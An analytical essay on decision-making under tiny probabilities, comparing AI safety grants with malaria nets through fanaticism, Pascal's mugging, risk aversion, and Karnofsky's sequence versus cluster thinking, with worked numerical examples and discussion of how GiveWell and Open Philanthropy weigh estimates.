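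Shulman used this point to argue against shrinking the whole product towards a prior. Astronomers have found and tracked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a vast future, some of that money probably did immense good. A donor whose prior practically rules out charities doing that much good must conclude that humanity almost certainly has no vast future. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought it absurd to predict the fate of civilisation from an intuition about charities.

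A donor persuaded by Shulman could shrink the estimated fall in risk and estimate the size of the future separately, using evidence such as Thorstad's on later dangers and birth rates. But with Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives, even if the estimated fall in risk is cut a thousandfold, the estimate is still a billion lives per $100. Shrinking the estimate this way can't settle whether a donor should accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough good, however small, outweighs a certain modest one.

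## Small probabilities of very large outcomes

Suppose that, after every correction, a donor still believes $100 million spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. A $1 million grant then has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, while $1 million of malaria nets saves about 200. The grant looks forty times as good as the nets. Yet the donor can be 99.9999% sure that the grant will make no difference to whether humanity survives, and that about 200 people will die whom the nets would have saved.

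Someone who maximises expected value should make the grant anyway, and accept even worse odds if enough lives are at stake. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends the general principle that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some greater good that would be better to have at that probability.

### A chain of small trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10^50,000 years of life, and dies that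 night.

Avoiding this result requires refusing one of the trades or denying that a series of improvements must end with something better than it began with. Refusing a trade means holding that a tiny fall in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity and call fanaticism recklessness.

The chain of trades doesn't show that the donor should make the grant, because it doesn't specify how large the payoff has to be. If each trade reduces the probability by 0.1%, it takes about 13,800 trades to get from certainty to one in a million. If the payoff also has to grow tenfold with each trade, no estimate of the future population comes close to the number required.

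A donor who accepts larger cuts in probability needs fewer trades. Twenty halvings turn a certainty into roughly a one-in-a-million chance. If the donor starts with 200 lives saved for certain and accepts each halving in exchange for a tenfold larger payoff, the chain ends at 2 × 10²² lives, which is less than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴. To prefer the grant for the sake of the 8 billion people alive today, the donor would have to accept each halving for a payoff only 2.4 times as large.

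### What it costs to refuse

Wilkinson admits that refusing one of the trades may not seem so bad, so he adds further arguments. Suppose that no payoff at one-in-a-million odds is better than saving 200 lives for certain. If some payoff at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both outcomes by 200 changes which is better, though every life still counts the same. If instead no payoff at those odds is better than any certain benefit, even a trivial one, then there must be two almost identical probabilities where an astronomical payoff at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

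In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen explains another argument, which starts from events nobody on Earth can affect. Suppose, to use round numbers, that a distant planet is equally likely to have any number of inhabitants from 0 to 999,999. On Earth, you can create either one happy life for certain, or 1,000,001 happy lives if that planet is empty and none otherwise.

With the safe option, the total number of lives is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000,000. With the gamble, it is 1,000,001 if the planet is empty, and otherwise equally likely to be anything from 1 to 999,999. The two options offer the same chances of the same totals, except that the gamble's best total is one higher. The gamble is better by stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

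If uncertainty about the distant planet shouldn't affect choices on Earth, the gamble is also better when we ignore the planet. The case becomes much like the grant if we replace each life with a group of 200. A one-in-a-million chance of creating just over 200 million lives is then better than creating 200 for certain, and the grant could save 8 billion lives.

The weak point in the argument for fanaticism is the assumption that uncertainty about places we can't affect never matters. Kosonen notes that the most general form of this assumption contradicts stochastic dominance when gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes. A narrower version, limited to gambles that are independent of what happens elsewhere, avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism, though the argument then needs a different example.

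Most people reject fanaticism because it sounds absurd, but Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In studies he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Fanatics also face a problem that doesn't depend on intuition. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and a game that takes n tosses creates 2ⁿ happy lives. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers an unplayed game to any result it could have. Kosonen describes a fanatic who owns a better version, with one extra life in every outcome. Once she learns its result, she will pay $100 to swap it for an unplayed ordinary game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 before learning the result to rule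 out the swap, even though she could keep the better game for free by declining every offer.

Infinite payoffs cause a further difficulty. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on malaria nets, which would save one life, and spending it on research that has a tiny chance of letting minds exist forever on exotic matter in the far future. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good. She would then have to choose between AI safety and nets mainly by which is more likely to lead to an infinite future.

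### Ignoring small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for their gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so if all of them maximise expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed.

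That answer works less well for AI risk, because everyone is trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, donors can buy at most 100,000 one-in-a-million reductions. Even if they bought them all, there would be a 90% chance humanity would have survived without their help.

The main objection to a threshold is that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose a donor ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000. The chance that this grant prevents extinction is below that, so the donor ignores it. But extinction itself has a probability of 10%, so the donor can't ignore it, and the grant makes it less likely. Under the same rule, a hundred donors with $1 million each should all ignore the benefit of their own grants, but if they pool their money, the chance of preventing extinction rises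 to one in 10,000 and they should count it.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how outcomes are described, but it still gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. This version doesn't reject the grant either. At a 10% probability, extinction is too likely to count as an extreme outcome, so a small reduction in its probability keeps almost its full value.

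Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for using zero, that evidence is sometimes too coarse to support a tiny probability. This fairly describes AI safety grants, since nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in 100 million. But the first saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, more than the 200 saved by nets, and the second saves only 80. Poor evidence is a reason to distrust both figures, but it isn't by itself a reason to use zero.

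### Capping the value of outcomes

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how good an outcome can be. As the total value approaches the cap, additional lives add less and less, so an option with a tiny chance of success can't become the best choice merely by adding more lives to its payoff.

Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people would then depend on how well things have gone elsewhere. If enough good lives had existed in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have almost no value. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its happy past are forged. If the records are true, value is already near the limit and further benefits hardly count. A policy that helps a few people only if the records are forged could therefore be better than one that helps everyone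 only if they are true.

Even with a cap, the donor may prefer the grant to nets. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that someone with a capped scale may prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to a guaranteed benefit. Suppose extinction scores zero, survival leads to a future close to the cap, and the cap is 10 billion times the value of the first life. If humanity survives, saving 200 more people adds almost nothing. If humanity goes extinct, saving them adds at most 200/10 billion of the cap. With a 10% risk of extinction, the expected gain from saving them is therefore about two billionths of the cap. The grant adds about a millionth, or 500 times as much.

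A donor might want a stricter rule that always ranks a guaranteed improvement above a small enough shift in probability. Tarsney proves that such a rule ranks some options in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first. The table shows an example with three equally likely states and the number of happy lives in each.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
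| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one step | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two steps | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three steps | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one life in every state and then removes four from a single state. With a million states, each step instead offers one extra life for certain, but with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,001. A donor who accepts every step goes from a guaranteed 1,000,001 lives to a guaranteed 1,000,000. To avoid this, the donor must sometimes give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny change in probability. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a middle position, on which reason requires neither fanatical preferences nor their opposite.

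### Risk aversion

A risk-averse donor would rather save 10 lives for certain than have an even chance of saving 9 or 11. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a function r adjusts the probabilities, so a chance p of saving N lives, and otherwise none, is worth r(p) × N. With r(p) = p², the grant is worth

(10⁻⁶)² × 8 billion = 0.008 lives,

compared with 200 for nets, if their effect is certain.

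A larger payoff can overcome this severe penalty. The grant is again the better option once more than 2 × 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, only twice Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure for the future population. Beckstead and Thomas object more generally that the risk-weighted theory is still fanatical unless it also caps the value of outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that the donor is risk-averse about the difference the grant makes. A donor who is risk-averse about how the world turns out should value the grant at more than its expected value. If extinction has probability x and survival is worth V, the future is worth (1 − x)²V to that donor. Lowering x by a small amount d adds about 2(1 − x)dV, which at a 10% risk is 1.8 times the gain in expected value. Saving 200 people whatever else happens still adds 200. Tarsney thinks people should ultimately care about how things turn out, and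 on that view risk aversion strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk whenever the risk is below 50%.

### Planning to refuse a mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) uses a dialogue to ask whether someone who maximises expected value could protect himself by planning ahead. A mugger has taken Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous number of happy days. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes he may make when judging the next mugger.

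Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever he guesses. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, and each mugger offers enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 by Pascal's own estimate:

| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Value given the average chance |
|---|---|---|
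| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 days |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | about 7,500 days |

Pascal's best plan is to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem least honest. He objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average. But a mugger who knew this would adjust the offer, and Pascal would then plan to accept every time.

Arnauld also imagines future donors who must choose between nets that prevent fevers and "magical machines" that would help far more people if they worked. He warns that such donors will probably overestimate small probabilities, even if their estimates are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If the true chance is one in a million and a donor is equally likely to say one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million, the average estimate is 3.7 in a million. If donors plan to adjust high estimates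 downward, the adjustment could easily remove a fortyfold advantage over nets. But the adjustment is always finite, so the machines would still have the higher expected value if their payoff were large enough.

### Whether AI risk is such a case

Many people who work on AI safety would reply that the catastrophe they are trying to prevent is not improbable. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. Tarsney notes that humanity might survive without a donor's help and might not survive with it. The donor slightly changes a probability that is neither tiny nor close to 1, as a voter does in an election.

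This describes the choice more accurately, but Tarsney doesn't think it removes the discomfort. Anyone who objects to giving up a certain benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of success will probably also object when the same sacrifice raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.0001%.

A better reason to accept small odds is the combined effect of the whole field. In the earliest example, $1 billion removed one fiftieth of a 10% risk. That is a one in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which few people would dismiss. If the money were split into 1,000 grants, the average grant would have a two in a million chance. If every donor refused because their own grant's chance was tiny, nobody would fund a programme that all of them thought worthwhile. With the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% risk and the same one-fiftieth reduction, the whole programme's chance would be about one in 42,000.

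Safety regulation is a weaker comparison. A rule that lowers a one-off risk of death by one in a million for each of 300 million people will save about 300 lives, and that total is fairly predictable if the accidents are independent, whereas an AI safety grant saves everyone or nobody. Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety work to wearing helmets and seatbelts. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that these precautions aren't fanatical, but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. A seatbelt protects the same person on thousands of journeys, so the small chances add up. Voting is closer to the AI case because one result affects everyone, but we can use past elections to estimate how often the vote is close, and we have no such record for AI catastrophes.

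How much a donor has to rely on the distant future depends on the price of reducing risk. Counting only present lives, the break-even price is $4 billion per basis point. A donor can therefore justify paying $100 million per basis point without counting future generations, but has to count them to justify the $10 billion implied by Greaves and MacAskill's low inputs. The $1 million grant in Tarsney's earlier model, with its 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success, would save 0.00016 present lives on average, so almost all of its value depends on a vast future.

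Relying on a vast future also makes the relevant probability smaller. Suppose the donor's reason for preferring the grant is that humanity might settle the Solar System, to which the donor gives one chance in 1,000, and that this requires the time of perils to end soon, to which the donor gives 5%. If these are independent of each other and of the grant's success, the chance of the grant leading to that future is

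10⁻⁶ × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 20 billion.

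## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A donor who dislikes acting on a one in 20 billion chance may object to the small probability itself or to the guesswork behind it. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, objects to the guesswork. He would happily pay $1 for a 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, if he knew the probability was right, but he would refuse the same offer from a stranger in the street. He published the paper alongside GiveWell's blog post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which describes two ways of making a decision.

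Someone using sequence thinking builds a single model of the situation, makes a best guess at every question in it, and accepts the conclusion. Someone using cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion, the record of similar projects and an expected-value calculation. They note which option each perspective supports, then weigh the results, capping the weight of the least reliable perspectives.

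### Vaccines or space colonies

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts. The vaccination charity loses 50% because its costs and evidence may look better than they are, and another 50% for doubts about the organisation:

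0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4.

The space charity loses 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccination charity, and 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record:

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000.

After these discounts, the space charity still ranks higher if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times as high. Estimates that count future people can easily exceed that threshold. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population figure makes AI safety 4,000 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, so it would still be twice as cost-effective after the same discounts. On their main estimate, it would be 20 billion times as cost-effective.

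A cluster thinker considers the same facts, including the calculation and its discounts. The space charity's high score counts only slightly in its favour because the estimate is so uncertain. The cluster thinker chooses the vaccination charity because it is a better organisation with expert support, a better record and a good score from a more reliable calculation. They make this choice without deciding how likely or how valuable space colonisation is.

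The cap applies whatever number the uncertain argument produces. If somebody argues on weak grounds that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, Karnofsky gives the argument no more weight than if the number were ten. He does not assume that the uncertain claim is improbable. If a calculation is reliable enough, as in much of engineering, it determines the conclusion under both methods.

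### Robustness and regression to normality

Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and better models. Two estimates can be equally precise but differ in robustness. Suppose one bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public, which you cautiously guess has a 50% chance. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but an afternoon of research could change your estimate only for the business. A conclusion can also be robust when the numbers are vague. Karnofsky would be confident about buying Apple shares at half their market price without knowing how likely they were to reach any particular price.

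Cluster thinkers often add a rule that Holden Karnofsky calls "regression to normality": the stranger the conclusion, the more robust the argument for it must be. One way to apply the rule is to count "what seems normal is good" as one of the perspectives they weigh.

An advocate can meet this demand by showing that a conclusion is less strange than it looks. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is not such a claim. An advocate can also reach the same conclusion in several ways, as Karnofsky did in *AI Timelines* by combining different methods of forecasting when such AI will arrive.

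Under this rule, a cluster thinker should demand less support for an AI safety grant today than in 2014, when worrying about extinction from AI seemed much odder. The median AI researcher now puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%. The lower bar is reasonable if researchers changed their minds because of evidence, but much less so if the idea merely became familiar.

### Arguments for capping uncertain perspectives

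One bad input can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, by listing ten conditions for it to work, each of which he thought was 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives a result between 0.1% and 11%. If the true probability of one condition is one in 100,000, that result is at least 50,000 times too high. It is also too high if he forgot an unlikely condition. Karnofsky thinks such mistakes usually make unconventional actions look better than they are. But a chain can also make a project look worse than it is. For example, a safety law might help even if researchers never solve alignment, and a model that requires both would leave out this benefit.

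Karnofsky also points to successful forecasters, who tend to combine several models and worry when their prediction is far from everyone else's. If one component of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion, its designers would look for a coding error. This comparison gives his argument some support, but it is limited because election forecasters know that a vote share lies between 0% and 100%, and they soon learn the result. The value of two charities really might differ by a large factor, and nobody will ever observe the value of a grant that might prevent extinction.

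Another argument draws on the case of people who know their judgement is impaired. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value shouldn't jump. They also shouldn't rely on discounting the estimate for drunkenness, because they would be choosing the size of the discount while drunk. An absolute limit on unusual actions is a better safeguard. Karnofsky admits that the comparison fits less well the more rational a person is relative to others, but he thinks it is easy to overrate one's own rationality.

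He adds that someone who lets one enormous goal outweigh everything else can justify terrible acts, as some Marxists did. On his view, the worse the means, the more robust the case for the end has to be. This requirement is useful for donors who think trillions of lives are at stake, since almost any harm looks small beside that number. It offers only partial protection, because people can be far too confident in an ideology and treat the case for it as robust.

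He also expects most of the good a donation does to come from effects nobody has thought of. A calculation can't include these, but he thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality often predict whether they will be good or bad. He compares a donor who knows little about a subject with an amateur share trader, who should assume that an apparent bargain is a mistake, however large the profit looks.

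Finally, he thinks sequence thinkers settle too soon on their best guess. Their models often depend on one or two quantities that are almost impossible to learn about, such as the value of space colonisation, so they keep debating those. A cluster thinker usually sees a close decision that many kinds of evidence could change, and therefore has more reason to investigate.

### Whether the mathematics supports a cap

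*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* tries to derive something like the cap from ordinary probability. Suppose that a donor has several models of what an action will achieve, and model i gives the estimate eᵢ. If somebody corrected its mistakes and added what was missing, the estimate would change by an unknown amount, with mean zero and standard deviation uᵢ. If these errors are normal and uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

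(e₁/u₁² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) / (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²).

This is the weighting from Karnofsky's 2011 post, except that the prior is now one model among several. It explains why he would treat the coin and the business differently. Suppose each bet costs $40 and has an expected profit of $10, but the investor's poor record suggests an average loss of $10, with an uncertainty of $10. If the uncertainty about the coin is $1, the combined estimate is a profit of $9.80. If the uncertainty about the business is $30, the combined estimate is a loss of $8, so the investor should turn it down.

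The formula has no cap. As in the 2011 version, a very large claim gains influence as it grows unless its uncertainty grows at least as fast as the square root of the claim's size.

Karnofsky makes an assumption of this kind about a charity that claims a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. A donor who is reluctant to give the claim a probability below one in a million arrives at 10⁴⁴ expected lives saved. Karnofsky objects that this donor has gone from being confused about a probability to being very confident in a surprising conclusion. If the corrected estimate could lie almost anywhere between zero and 10⁴⁹, the calculation provides hardly any information, and the donor should go back to what they know about donations in general. This argument is persuasive when the donor has no idea where the estimate should lie, but it doesn't show that every calculation about the distant future is so uninformative.

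Nick Beckstead raised a deeper problem in the comments on the GiveWell post. Suppose one model gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089,

although the second model makes any value near 1,000 almost impossible. Karnofsky thought 1,089 was defensible, because the first model is far more certain. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another reader, replied to examples of this kind that when two confident models disagree so much, the truth probably isn't in between, and one of the models is badly wrong.

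Beckstead suggested giving each model a probability of being right and averaging their estimates by those probabilities. With equal probabilities, the answer here is 5,500. For extreme claims, this method and Karnofsky's give very different results. In Karnofsky's worked example, three models have means of about 156 billion, 2,463 and 2,495, and his method combines them into a distribution with a mean of 5,289. Beckstead's method, with equal probabilities, gives about 52 billion.

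Karnofsky agreed that Beckstead's method is correct when exactly one of the models can be true, but he thought donors more often have several overlapping ways of looking at one question. Both situations occur in estimates for AI safety. Two rough guesses at how much a grant lowers the risk are overlapping views of the same quantity, so Karnofsky's method suits them. But the time of perils hypothesis is either true or false, and if it is true the future may be vast. A donor who gives it a 5% chance has to count 5% of that future's value, and nothing in Karnofsky's formula justifies ignoring it.

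The result also depends on how much the models have in common. Suppose a calculation puts a grant at 10,000 times as good as nets, with an error of two orders of magnitude, while three outside views (experts, past results and common sense) each put it at equally good, with an error of one order. The formula, applied to logarithms, makes the grant about twice as good as nets. But the three outside views may all reflect the same conventional opinion. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, a generalised formula from the reader Colin Rust makes the grant about five times as good.

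For strongly dependent models, the paper suggests taking the geometric mean of their probability densities. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this can undermine the paper's main claim. If one model's density falls as 1/x³ for large x, its mean is finite. Combining it with a nearly flat model gives a density that falls as 1/x^1.5 across the flat model's range, so an almost uninformative model can raise the mean without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped with the paper, accepted the correction. Karnofsky had warned that the model might be badly flawed, and he said in the comments that it was poorly suited to making actual decisions.

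### What sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky would rather see the world gain more sequence thinking than more cluster thinking. He thinks effective altruists pay too little attention to what is normal, while most other people pay far too much. Someone who follows an argument without stopping at every conventional objection can discover things that a cluster thinker would dismiss. Even if the conclusion is wrong as it stands, it may contain an important insight.

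A written chain of reasoning also lets others find the step they disagree with. Karnofsky said GiveWell's cost-effectiveness work had probably helped more by forcing staff to clarify and debate their views than by showing that some top charities were better than others. Converting every factor to one unit also makes it harder to ignore scale, as people do when they care hardly more about 2,000 deaths than about 200.

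He had sometimes been too cautious himself. He at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. These ideas seemed to him like naive chains of logic, but he came to think that their advocates had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. The cap had worked as intended in those cases, but he had set it too low because he underestimated how robust the arguments were.

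He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice. He makes an exception for promising new ideas, which people may act on before they are robust if doing so helps test and improve them and doesn't displace better bets. His example is GiveWell, whose early estimates of the cost of saving a life were far too optimistic. Its recommendations did less good than donors thought, but supporting them helped build a better organisation. Early AI safety grants could have qualified for the same exception if they paid for people who would examine the arguments.

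### Objections to cluster thinking

When somebody refutes one of a cluster thinker's reasons, the thinker can answer that several others remain. Helen Toner, a reader, noted that this looks very much like rationalisation. Beckstead worried more about doing it himself, because if he has ten arguments, hardly anyone will bother to refute enough of them at once. Karnofsky agreed that cluster thinking and rationalisation are hard to tell apart and said he often mistook each for the other. He added that people can also rationalise with a calculation by choosing convenient guesses. They can, but critics can at least see the guesses. Beckstead's remedy is to re-examine his other arguments whenever one of them is badly weakened.

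Robert Wiblin objected that capped weights keep discoveries that ought to matter from affecting decisions. For example, a donor who believes the solar system is all there is might give a space charity full marks for scale and still prefer another charity. If astronomers then discover that the universe contains 10²² stars, the donor's choice stays the same because the space charity already has full marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often than sequence thinkers but fail when the most is at stake, so they do better in a typical case but worse on average.

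Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged, and that the drunk person's calculation is clearly irrational, not just usually wrong. But in Wiblin's case the astronomy is robust, and the uncertainty is about whether the charity makes colonisation more likely. A careful cluster thinker could cap only that uncertain part and let the size of the universe count in full, but large numbers would then dominate the decision again.

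Beckstead also worried that certainty would count for too much. If an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but not taking it might cause a nuclear meltdown, that risk should outweigh the other concerns even though it is uncertain. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits how much weight an argument can have but doesn't set that weight, so a moderately certain argument can still matter a lot if the stakes are high.

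Capping the weight given to a speculative calculation can also make a donor's choices inconsistent. Suppose that, when comparing two grants, a donor gives the one with the higher speculative estimate one point for each factor of ten between them, up to a maximum of one point. By that calculation, grant B is ten times as good as A, and C is ten times as good as B. On more reliable considerations, A is 0.8 points better than B, and B is 0.8 points better than C. The donor then prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, because C's hundredfold advantage still earns only one point against A's 1.6.

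| Comparison | Speculative calculation | Reliable considerations | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 for B | 0.8 for A | B |
| C against B | 1 for C | 0.8 for B | C |
| C against A | 1 for C (2 before the cap) | 1.6 for A | A |

The donor prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and so could keep switching between them for ever. Capping each grant's score, instead of the difference between two grants, makes the preferences consistent. But two grants above the cap then get the same score even if one looks a million times better, which is the problem Wiblin complained about.

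Carl Shulman suggested that sequence thinkers could avoid many extreme results without a cap. He thought estimates for two causes often differ by many orders of magnitude because someone counts the effects on future generations for only one of them. Malaria nets also change the future, and the gap should shrink if one makes the most ambitious plausible case for both causes. Karnofsky agreed that it would shrink to some extent, but expected the remaining guesses about long-run effects to be uncertain enough to outweigh everything else.

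### Choosing the weights in practice

Combining models is difficult even when they nearly agree. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses an entry to GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. The entrants combined direct evidence that cleaner water prevents deaths with an estimate from indirect evidence. Depending on how the two were weighted, the benefits could be about 50% lower or 40% higher than in GiveWell's earlier analysis. Another version of the essay, *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, gives figures for a chlorination programme in Kenya. The direct evidence suggested a reduction in deaths of about 8%, and the indirect evidence 3.5%. Weighting by uncertainty put three quarters of the weight on the indirect evidence and gave a combined estimate of 4.6%. These two models differ by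 little more than a factor of two, and both rest on data.

GiveWell still defended cluster thinking nearly a decade after Karnofsky's post. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which it published in December 2023, argues that a simulation can't reveal effects its designers left out, so staff should also ask what experts think and whether an organisation has a good record. Cost-effectiveness estimates remain GiveWell's most important perspective. GiveWell concedes that relying on one model may be more consistent, and that it has no settled view of how much weight to give considerations outside the model.

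### One AI safety grant, judged both ways

The earlier $1 million grant looked 40 times as good as nets because of its one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction. Suppose that chance is a raw guess. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the grant saves 100 million in expectation, or 500,000 times as many as nets. A sequence thinker who discounts the grant 2,000 times as heavily as nets, as in Karnofsky's example, would value it at a fiftieth as much as nets if only present people count and 250 times as much if future people count too, so the decision depends entirely on whether future people count.

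A cluster thinker might score the grant as follows, with one point for each factor of ten and a lower cap on less robust perspectives. The caps, and the strengths in the last three rows, are invented for illustration.

| Perspective | Strength and direction | Cap | Points for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with present lives | 40 times, for the grant | 1 | +1 |
| Calculation with future lives | 500,000 times, for the grant | 0.5 | +0.5 |
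| Evidence that this kind of work succeeds | 10 times, for nets | 1.5 | −1 |
| Possibility that the grant raises the risk | 3 times, for nets | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rule of guarding against the worst dangers | 3 times, for the grant | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The grant wins by half a point, partly because of the last row, which reflects a rule Karnofsky endorses. However, both calculations use the same one-in-a-million guess, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The result would be a tie without the future-lives row, and the nets would win with a slightly lower cap on the present-lives calculation. A future population 10 billion times larger would not change the result.

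Better evidence would help the grant even if it didn't change the best guess. Suppose the donor studies similar grants, still thinks one in a million is about right, and is now confident enough to raise the cap on the present-lives calculation to 2. That row then counts for its full 1.6 points, and the grant wins by about 0.6 points without any credit for future people. A sequence thinker who had taken the raw guess literally would still get a multiple of 40.

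## How large funders combine estimates with judgement

Karnofsky, who recommended cluster thinking for final decisions, co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was its chief executive. Neither Coefficient Giving nor GiveWell bases a decision on an expected-value estimate alone. A funder can use an estimate to divide money between causes, to rank grants within a cause, or to persuade donors. Funders' own accounts show that estimates matter most for ranking grants, and that they matter much more in global health than in AI safety.

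### Dividing money between causes

Open Philanthropy divided its money by worldview diversification, putting significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that most of our impact comes through the long-term future.

He starts with the case against diversifying. GiveWell estimated that its top charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys

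200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years,

or one for a cent. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as cost-effective for someone who values chickens and humans equally, and worthless for someone who thinks chickens don't matter. Few views make the two options about equally good, so one worldview is probably far better than the rest. A 1% chance that a worldview is 10,000 times better might seem enough reason to give it everything.

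Karnofsky's reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while splitting it equally does 5 + 9 = 14.

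An unequal split does even better. If the same rule holds at every level of spending, good done grows as spending to the power 0.3, and one can calculate the best division for any advantage:

| Advantage of the best worldview | Equal split | Everything on the best | Best possible split | Share for the best worldview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
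| 40 times | 49 | 80 | 82.6 | 96% |
| 500,000 times | 500,009 | 1 million | 1 million | over 99.99% |

The last two rows use the earlier multiples for a $1 million AI safety grant compared with malaria nets, counting first only present people and then 10¹⁴ future lives. A funder that took either multiple literally would give almost everything to AI safety, even with these steeply diminishing returns. Karnofsky accepts that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He diversifies because, for reasons close to cluster thinking, he tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. His argument therefore applies only to someone who has already decided not to take the estimates literally.

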